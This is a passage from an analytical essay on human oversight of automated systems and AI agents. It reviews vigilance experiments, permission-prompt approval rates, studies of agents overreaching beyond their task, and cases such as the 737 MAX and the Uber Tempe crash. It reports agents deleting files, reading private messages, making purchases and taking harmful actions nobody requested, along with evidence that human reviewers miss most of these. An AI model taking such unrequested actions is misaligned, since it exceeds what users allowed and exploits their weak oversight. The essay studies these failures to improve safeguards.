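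People who expected a second inspection searched about as thoroughly as people working alone. They uncovered 89.5% of each image on average, compared with 88.6% for those working alone, and took about as long. They found 4.5 of the nine targets in each block, compared with 3.6, but this difference was not statistically significant. When asked whether they had sometimes relied on their partner to get a short rest, they gave an average answer of 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. Cymek also reviews earlier experiments on materials testing and chemical production in which first inspectors did no worse when they knew someone would check after them.

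This experiment seems to be the closest anyone has come to varying people's belief that mistakes will be fixed later. Its result counts against the idea that this belief makes people careless, but it isn't conclusive. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences. The first inspectors knew nothing about how good their partner was, so they may have had little confidence in the second check. They were also doing the inspection themselves, which may hold a person's attention better than supervising a machine that does it.

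In a further experiment, second inspectors could see the marks left by the first. They spent significantly less time on the images than the first inspectors, but the number of targets they found did not differ significantly, and they raised fewer false alarms. Spending less time on a second check is not necessarily a failure of vigilance. In both experiments, two people together found more targets than one person alone.

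The results are worse for people who monitor the same system at the same time. Cymek describes experiments with a simulated chemical plant in which people cross-checked an automated system less often when they had a partner. In one experiment, the two partners together checked no more of the system's decisions than a person working alone.

People seem to relax more when a capable checker has visibly done the work, or is doing it alongside them, than when they only know that a check will follow. If that carries over to AI agents, a message that the agent has reviewed its own deletions could reduce the manager's attention more than a general assurance that the technicians keep backups. A developer can also add such a message easily, even if the review is poor.

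### When mistakes are cheap to undo

Other experiments have examined how people behave when they can reverse an action or decision, but the choices were their own rather than a machine's. O'Hara and Payne (1999), in *Planning and the user interface*, gave people a sliding puzzle and made it harder for some of them to undo a move. Those people planned more and solved the puzzle in fewer moves. A delay after every move had the same effect in another puzzle and in a task resembling office administration.

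So people plan further ahead when moves are harder to undo. Planning less when moves are easy to undo makes sense in a puzzle, because trying a move and taking it back can be quicker than working everything out beforehand. It would be a poor habit when supervising an agent that sends email, because a sent email is hard to take back. The experiments changed how hard moves actually were to undo, so they don't show what people do when they misjudge that difficulty. Planning one's own moves also differs from monitoring someone else's. A person who has planned less may even watch the results more closely, because they need the results to decide what to do next.

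Research on decisions suggests the opposite. Bullens, van Harreveld and Förster, in *Keeping one's options open* (2011), reported two experiments on decisions people could still change. In one, ideas related to the decision remained more accessible in people's minds than neutral ones. In the other, people who had made a reversible decision had less working memory available and felt more regret. The researchers attribute these results to people continuing to think about the options for as long as the options matter. *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility*, a review of this research, also concludes that reversible decisions leave people less satisfied and more regretful, even though people generally want to be able to change their minds.

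On this account, a manager who can still undo a deletion might keep thinking about it, which counts against the simple view that an undo button puts people's minds at rest. But she might think about her choice without watching the agent more closely. She might spend the afternoon wondering whether she should have let the agent handle the supplier's mail at all, and with less working memory to spare, she might be worse at spotting the missing contract. Also, the only decision she made herself was to delegate. The agent made the others, and she cannot have second thoughts about a deletion she doesn't know about.

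The regret also seems to conflict with the forecasting experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people who could adjust a model's forecasts were more satisfied than those who had to follow them. This may be because the forecasters made their adjustment and moved on, while a reversible decision stays open. Neither line of research measured how closely people monitored an autonomous system, so the conflict matters less for vigilance than for how people feel about having the final say.

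### How people supervise coding agents

People who use AI agents at work face all of these considerations at once. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Their agents often ask for permission before acting. The 107 respondents who went on to the permissions questions could choose more than one answer, and they described their supervision as follows.

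| What practitioners said they did | Share |
|---|---|
| Interrupted, redirected or stopped the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
| Checked the result once the agent had finished | 52.3% |
| Set limits before the agent started | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Reviewed changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watched which files the agent read | 26.2% |

Just over half reviewed the work after the agent had finished, but the answers overlap, so some of them also watched the agent while it was running. The survey doesn't show how many always waited until the end.

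Stakes had the most influence on how closely people looked. About 70% paid more attention when the work was important or risky, and 77% checked a permission request more carefully if the agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges. As in the complacency experiments, people paid less attention after good experiences: 32% watched less after an agent had performed reliably several times, and 34% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Time pressure could override all these factors. One interviewee said that, with three hours left to deliver something, they read none of the code, tested whether it worked and shipped it.

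The evidence on reversibility comes mainly from the interviews and is mixed. One practitioner relied on backups and on Git, a system that keeps earlier versions of code, to make mistakes recoverable, but was still wary of deletions, asked the agent to explain them, and preferred to do them by hand. Three others paid less attention when the agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. Salerno and colleagues conclude that people consider both the type of action and whether they can undo it, and they recommend that permission requests state whether and how the action can be rolled back.

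People may be right to pay less attention to an agent in a sandbox, provided that the sandbox contains the agent's mistakes. One survey respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools so as not to have to pay attention all the time. A secure sandbox is meant to reduce the need for watching, so an employer who builds one has little reason to complain when staff stop watching. The danger is that people will carry the same habits over to a production system or a live mailbox.

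These findings are all self-reports from volunteers, who may care about permissions more than most people. The volunteers also seem to overstate how much attention they pay. In the survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully. Experiments on approval tasks give more direct evidence of how many harmful actions such readers stop.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), another study of people who use agents, found much the same influences on oversight: the stakes, the time available, interest in the task and confidence in the AI. Some participants chose to disengage because they thought the task didn't deserve more effort. In another situation, the same people could fail to notice that their oversight had become inadequate.

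Some of them kept prompting, approving actions and asking the AI to fix whatever was wrong, but thought little about the content and paid attention only to whether the final result worked. Like the students who moved a mouse over every circuit board, they were involved at each step but could still miss the defect. Repeatedly asking for a fix works tolerably well when a mistake stops a program from running, because the person can see that something is still wrong. The office manager has no such signal, so she could keep asking her agent to fix the inbox until it looked tidy and not notice that the signed contract was gone.

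## Do human reviewers catch the harmful actions?

How closely people watch an agent matters mainly because it affects how many mistakes they stop. Researchers can measure this with a catch rate, the share of harmful actions or errors that a reviewer stops. To calculate it, they need to know which actions are harmful, so they usually plant some. They should also count the harmless actions that the reviewer refuses, because a reviewer who refused everything would have a perfect catch rate but would keep the agent from doing anything.

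If the manager refuses a harmful action beforehand, she has nothing to repair, so r is 1 in the expected-loss formula. Her loss then depends only on c, the chance that she refuses when she should.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission by default before running commands or changing files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how people answer such requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

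143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. If the manager caught mistakes at that rate, her expected loss would be about £43 a batch, compared with £50 if she approved everything without reading it.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering many permission requests. But fatigue can't be the main reason the testers did so badly, since they approved about five in six even early on. The decline may also have another cause, because Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to present the dangerous command, and testers who went through 50 prompts may have differed from those who saw only a few.

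Anthropic had a commercial reason to publicise these results. In its article, the company announces that an automated check will take over most approvals and reports that the check blocked 89% of the same commands. The article doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also omits the number of harmless prompts the testers refused.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command wrecked the database. A developer might read a command more carefully if it could destroy a month of her own work. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment cannot show whether a few people read every command or most people read them occasionally. The difference matters to employers because they can select careful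 reviewers only if some people are reliably careful.

Anthropic had a model grade sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database. This is weak evidence about ordinary sessions, because the safety systems had selected these. Users also may not have read and approved each harmful action, since they can set rules that let whole classes of commands through.

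### Approving almost everything

The same article reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

These approval rates alone can't distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one, because most prompts are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Suppose the mailbox agent asks for permission 1,000 times and ten of the requests would do harm. A manager who judged every request correctly would approve 99% of them, while one who refused 30 at random would approve 97% and probably stop none of the harmful ones.

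Late in their sessions, the testers refused about 5% of the dangerous commands. As a rough comparison, ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts about as often as ordinary users do, they had almost stopped distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones.

Users are much more critical of plans than of permission prompts, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan sets out what the agent intends to do in a form people can argue with, whereas a permission prompt shows a single command and may be one of dozens that day. This suggests that people will review an agent's proposals when they have something worth judging. But a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the user caught a mistake, because they may have preferred another approach.

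Many people turn off permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A product that turns those approvals into standing permission could stop asking users who approved only because they were tired.

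Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice is consistent with its experiment if people review rare, important changes more carefully than routine prompts, but the experiment didn't test whether they do.

### Interrupting instead of approving

People who stop approving individual actions may supervise the agent in other ways. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published six months before the results on the testers, analysed millions of interactions with Claude. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. Yet interruptions became more common too. People with around ten sessions behind them interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn lasts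 from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users still oversee the agent but have changed their strategy. They let it work and step in when something goes wrong or needs redirecting. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) supports the idea that oversight takes several forms. It found that developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent, monitored it live and reviewed its work afterwards.

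Other explanations also fit the figures, and Anthropic acknowledges some of them. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. New users had less reason to interrupt, because the default settings already stopped the agent for their approval. The rates are also averages across users with similar experience, so the users who approve everything automatically may not be the ones who interrupt.

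People's reasons for interrupting agents raise more doubt about whether they catch harmful actions. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17% of cases the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Users also stopped the agent because they already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. Stopping a harmful action is not among the common reasons listed, although some of the corrections may have done that.

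The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so they may have intervened less because it needed less help.

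Oversight seems to change form as people gain experience. But these usage figures don't measure what share of harmful actions people catch, so they can't show whether interrupting stops more harm than approving did. An interruption also has to come in time, and the median turn lasts only about 45 seconds.

To interrupt for a good reason, people must notice that something is wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* reports a controlled experiment that tested whether they do. Each of 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills completed six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions explained that the check covered only basic functionality.

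Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but resolved only 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the tasks' widely varying difficulty. Participants also resolved 51% of the defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first, after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out. Either the feedback or practice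 could explain this improvement.

Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents had no detectable relationship with success. This counts against the idea that long-time users of agents develop an instinct for when to step in, at least for mistakes that produce no visible failure.

### Requests in plain language

Many permission prompts show commands that only a programmer can read, so people might catch more harmful actions if the prompts described the consequences in ordinary words. Yan (2026) tried this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry.

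Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. Of the 18 actions it attempted, eleven were necessary for the day's stated goals and seven went beyond them, which Yan calls overreach. One group decided on every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group first set standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each category, they could tell the agent to go ahead, ask first or never act.

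The table gives the share of requests for each overreach action that people approved.

| Overreach action | Decided on every action | Model referred some actions | Set standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
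| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of overreach actions, while those with standing rules blocked about 40%. Across the three groups, 386 of 791 overreach actions went ahead. Participants had explicitly approved 371 of these, and the other 15 ran automatically because a participant's rule allowed them.

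The standing rules failed mostly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent the decision back to them during the day, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. In 56 of these cases, the participant had said beforehand that the agent should never take that action, but participants still approved 24 of them.

Approval fatigue doesn't explain this well, because the group with standing rules approved more despite seeing an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the group that decided on everything. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel already protected, but Yan did not collect their reasons. The comparison is also uneven, because the group with standing rules saw requests only for actions that their rules had not already settled. Yan also added participants to that group after the initial random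 assignment, although those recruited earlier showed a similar pattern.

Participants in all three groups, including the one that let through the most overreach, reported a high degree of control, with no reliable difference between groups. A company would therefore learn very little about an agent's safety by asking users whether they feel in control of it.

An action can overreach without causing harm. Many people would be glad to have an assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, and a participant who approved the call arguably made it part of the task. Excluding that call, the group that decided on every action refused 68% of the overreaching actions.

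Even so, that group did far better than Anthropic's testers. The two groups differed in many ways, but the tasks may explain much of the gap. Yan's participants read plain descriptions, had no other work to do and spent about eight seconds on each decision. More than a third of the requests they saw were overreach, whereas each tester saw one dangerous command per session, and rare targets are easy to miss. Anthropic's experiment is closer to everyday use in this respect, because people would soon stop using an agent that overreached in seven of every 18 actions.

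### Experts and a wrong mark

The testers may not have understood the dangerous command, and Yan's participants had only a short description. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, studied experts who had all the information they needed. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise, a list of which of the five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which made 8 the fair mark, and others saw one, which made it 2. The researchers randomly attributed the suggested mark to a colleague or to an AI grading system. The teachers then gave their own mark.

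The suggested mark was always three points off. The table shows how far the teachers' own marks were from the fair one, on average.

| Suggested mark | From a colleague | From an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers were more willing to let a harsh mark stand if they thought it came from an AI system. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap between the AI and human labels was 0.30 points, or 22% of the average error under the human label. The label made no significant difference for lenient marks.

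The errors that remained under both labels matter more than the label itself. Even with the correct answers marked for them, the teachers on average removed only between a third and just over half of the error. Goulas and colleagues observe that the teachers stayed close to whatever mark someone had suggested. People who review an agent's proposals could have the same difficulty, because they too start from a suggested answer.

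Some teachers may have had other reasons for their marks. Several commented that grading should take account of illness, learning difficulties or a child's circumstances at home, so they may not have accepted that four correct answers out of five must earn an 8. Moving the fair mark up or down by a point gave similar results. Each teacher marked only one exercise, so fatigue was not a cause, but the exercise was part of an online survey and no real student suffered from a bad mark.

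It is less clear why the AI label mattered. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of its effect to teachers seeing a harsh AI grader as competent. Yet teachers rated human graders as more competent in both situations, and the researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks. The label had the clearest effect among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but the differences between these groups are uncertain.

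Other experts trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment also responded too weakly to AI predictions, yet put in less effort when a prediction came with high confidence. Distrusting a machine doesn't necessarily make people check its work, and a manager told to be more sceptical of her agent might refuse more of its harmless requests without catching more of the harmful ones.

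## What happens when designers count on a person to correct the machine?

Designers decide how much to rely on a human reviewer long before she sees a permission prompt. The company that makes the manager's agent has to estimate c, the chance that she corrects a serious mistake in time. Suppose a safeguard would prevent half of all serious mistakes and cost £10 a batch. If the manager would catch and repair nine mistakes in ten without it, the safeguard saves only £2.50 a batch, which is less than it costs. If she would catch three in ten, it saves £17.50. So if the company assumes she catches nine in ten when she really catches three, it will leave out a safeguard she needs.

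Aircraft manufacturers make the same kind of judgement in a formal safety assessment. They list the ways a system could fail and rate each failure by how bad its effects would be. The rating determines how reliable the equipment must be and what backups, procedures and training it needs. If the assessors assume that pilots will respond quickly and correctly, they rate the failure as less severe, and the system gets less protection.

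### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 346 people on board. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed too high an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down.

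Pilots could override MCAS in two ways. Trim switches on the control wheel stopped or reversed the stabiliser's movement, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. Two cutout switches disconnected the electric motor, and the pilots then had to adjust the stabiliser by hand.

According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would readily recognise the resulting movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the control column, and would follow the procedure they had memorised for a runaway stabiliser, which includes the cutout switches. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance,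 and Boeing used them for flight controls on all its models.

On that basis, Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", which is above "minor" and below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major failure might add to the crew's workload or reduce their control of the aircraft.

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the rating was too low to require redundant features such as multiple sensors. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, so a single faulty sensor could set it off. Boeing had built a more cautious version for a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots deactivate it by pulling back on the stick. The committee's Democratic staff wrote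 the report, which is harshly critical of Boeing but draws much of its evidence from the company's own emails and test records.

In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the maximum stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Pilots tried the change in a simulator, and Boeing kept the hazard rating at "major".

In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. The pilots felt the column get heavier and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, but they got none of the other warnings that a real sensor failure would set off.

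### Four seconds to respond

The FAA presumed in its guidance that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and complete the procedure within four seconds, and Boeing assumed they would respond to MCAS in the same way. The committee cites a review in which aviation authorities from several countries found no studies to support the guidance on reaction times.

Boeing had reason to doubt that every pilot would react fast enough. In a simulator test in 2012, one of its pilots reacted in about four seconds with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked colleagues whether they should assume that some pilots would be too slow. Boeing repeated the ten-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA, and Boeing found no record of sharing those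 documents. The programme's chief engineer approved MCAS without knowing that a pilot had reacted so slowly, that the system relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

The pilots in the 2012 test were in a tightening turn, so the result doesn't directly contradict a rating for normal flight. But it showed that a delay of a few seconds could make a manageable fault fatal, and that even a professional test pilot could react too slowly.

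Boeing also made the fault harder for airline pilots to recognise. Hours after managers approved the more powerful MCAS, the 737's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove references to it from the crew manual. The FAA agreed, and most 737 MAX pilots did not know MCAS existed. The committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about the redesign.

### What the crews faced

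The same fault occurred on three flights, one of which landed safely. Each time, the left sensor read far too high. The captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall, and the instruments on the two sides showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS also began pushing the nose down.

The Lion Air flight to Jakarta on 28 October 2018 landed safely. The crew countered several nose-down movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told them what to do. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor, turned it back on, saw the fault return and turned the motor off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

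A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next day. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots fully countered all but the last few of these movements, but countering one did not prevent the next. All 189 people on board died.

By March 2019 the FAA had described the fault in an emergency directive and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave the motor disconnected. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 discussed the switches and, based on the flight data, appear to have used them. But the aircraft was already out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, they apparently turned the motor back on and briefly trimmed the nose up. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

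The pilots in both crashes had a control that could disable MCAS. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, the difficulty seems to have been working out which fault was causing all the warnings. The Ethiopian pilots apparently worked it out, but by then the cutout switches could prevent further movements without undoing the earlier ones. Both crews had very little time. The committee reports that, in a simulator, investigators found the control column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot did not counter.

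The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings would affect pilots. It compared the 737 MAX crashes with that of Air France flight 447 in 2009, in which a succession of failure messages did not help the crew to diagnose blocked speed sensors. The NTSB said separately that it had not analysed the 737 MAX pilots' actions, which it left to the accident investigators. Its findings therefore cover what Boeing assumed and tested, not how well another crew would have done.

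The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Among other things, it wanted manufacturers to consider every warning that might accompany a fault, and to limit the harm if pilots didn't respond as assumed. It also wanted the FAA to develop reliable methods for checking such assumptions, and standards for displays that help pilots see what to do first. In the expected-loss formula, a manufacturer would have to measure c under realistic conditions and make the system safer in case c was low.

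### The Uber crash in Tempe

Boeing relied on pilots to respond to a rare fault, whereas Uber relied on a person to watch continuously for anything its test car could not handle. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with one operator behind the wheel. The table follows the reconstruction in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

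| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected the pedestrian | Looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicted no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Located an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it | Still looking down |
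| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and suppressed braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looked up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator steered | Began to steer |

The sensors detected the pedestrian when she was just over 100 metres away, and by a rough calculation the car could have stopped in about 40 metres without exceeding the software's braking limits. But whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the record of its past positions. The design also made no allowance for jaywalkers. As a result, the software did not predict that she would be in the car's path until it was too late to stop within those limits.

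Uber had left most of the emergency braking to the operator. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and the operator could take over, but it did not alert her during that second. Uber was worried that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. If the software still could not avoid a collision after that second, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

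Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking were also off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies thought the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its systems on. They would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. They avoided the pedestrian in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so a real car might have done worse.

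The operator's instructions were to watch the road with her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. That evening, she looked down towards the console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. One glance, on the road where the crash later happened, lasted 26.5 seconds. Uber had switched to one operator per car, so nobody beside her could tell her to look up.

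The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact. Without assigning blame, it named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment, supervision and measures against complacency as contributing factors.

Even an attentive operator would have had to judge when to act. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. The tablet beside the wheel showed the route and the car's movement, so the operator would not have learned from it that the software was having trouble classifying the pedestrian. She would have had to see the pedestrian, predict her path and decide that the car would not respond. Waiting to see whether the car would brake would have used up time the operator needed to brake herself.

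### Looking without acting

Researchers at Volvo tested whether watching the road is enough for drivers to intervene when a self-driving car needs them to. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable self-driving car for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to intervene.

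Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the drivers had explicit instructions about the car's limits and their own responsibility. Yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

Victor and colleagues attribute this to the drivers' expectations. After half an hour of faultless driving, a driver can recognise an obstacle and still believe that the car will deal with it. By the time she realises that it won't, she may be too close to stop. In the circuit-board experiment, by contrast, people seem to have uncovered defects without registering them.

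The drivers knew they were on a test track, and some may have trusted the researchers not to let them hit anything dangerous. Others may have thought a garbage bag was harmless. The result still casts doubt on using a camera to check that supervisors are watching the road, because these drivers would have passed that check. Most of the drivers, 72%, did avoid the object. That rate would be excellent for someone approving an agent's commands, but it is too low to rely on in a car that has no other way to avoid a collision.

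### Patriot and Aegis

Human supervisors can also make the opposite mistake and override a machine that is right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, two air-defence systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar and can shoot them down. People have similar authority over both. They can identify each radar contact themselves or leave that to the system. They can order every shot themselves, or let the system fire on its own while they watch and can halt it.

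The Army and Navy trained people to use this authority differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot and warned that operators have very little time to decide about an incoming ballistic missile. Critics said the training emphasised rote drills over judgement. Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents in the 2003 Iraq war. Two of them involved misclassified coalition aircraft and killed three people. In some of these incidents, the system was not in automatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement against a wrongly identified target. Human confirmation did not help, because the operator had learned to react quickly and trust the system.

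The Navy assigns several trained sailors to identify a contact, and they can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A training manual warns them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may malfunction. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported that it was military and descending. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had received warnings of a possible attack.

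The expected-loss formula leaves out this kind of error because it assumes that people change only what the machine gets wrong. Suppose the manager catches nine in ten of her agent's serious mistakes but also spoils one good batch in a hundred, at the same cost of £1,000 each. Spoiling good batches adds £9.50 a batch to her expected loss, nearly twice the £5 that remains from the agent's own mistakes.

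Training and default settings probably influenced which way each crew erred, but two systems and a few incidents are too little evidence to tell by how much. The incidents happened 15 years apart and in very different circumstances. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes incident, so its warnings may not reflect how that crew had trained. More scepticism also brings risks, since a Patriot crew that double-checked every contact might have spared the coalition aircraft but been too slow to stop a missile.

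### Accidents that people prevent

Accident reports give a one-sided picture of human correction because investigators mostly study cases where it failed. In testimony to the Senate, the NTSB linked the large majority of the 36,560 deaths on US roads in 2018 to human error. Nobody has a comparable count of the deaths that drivers prevented. Defenders of human override can fairly argue that pilots and operators correct many faults that never appear in the statistics.

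The Lion Air crew who landed safely on 28 October may have prevented a crash. In the maintenance log, the captain mentioned several warnings but not the cutout switches, so the next crew did not know what had worked. An intervention can even count against the person who made it. Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in self-driving mode before the Tempe crash. In one of these, the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Swerving may have prevented a much worse collision, but the records list the event as a crash.

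To find out how often people prevent accidents, a company would have to log every intervention and estimate what would have happened without it, perhaps by replaying the sensor data through the software in a simulator. Uber asked its operators to mark whether they had taken over because of a potential hazard. An operator's opinion isn't enough, though, because she may believe she prevented a crash when the car was about to brake by itself.

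The company would also have to count the hazards that people missed and the interventions that made matters worse. If operators prevented 95 collisions and failed to prevent five, their catch rate would be 95%. If they prevented five and failed to prevent five, it would be 50%. The accident statistics would show five collisions in both cases.

Logs from everyday use would still contain few examples of rare faults like the one on the 737 MAX. Researchers could study these faults by introducing them without warning in a simulator, with all the alarms a real fault would cause, and recording how many crews recover and how long they take. They should use ordinary airline crews as well as test pilots, and include crews who have never heard of the fault.

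If a person caught most of a machine's errors, that would be a good reason to keep the person in charge, but it would not justify removing protections that catch what the person misses. Boeing could have given MCAS a second sensor and still let pilots switch the system off. After the Tempe crash, Uber made Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available while Uber's own software was driving. It also changed that software to brake as hard as its limits allowed, even when braking could no longer prevent a collision.

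## Can an AI agent's mistakes be put right afterwards?

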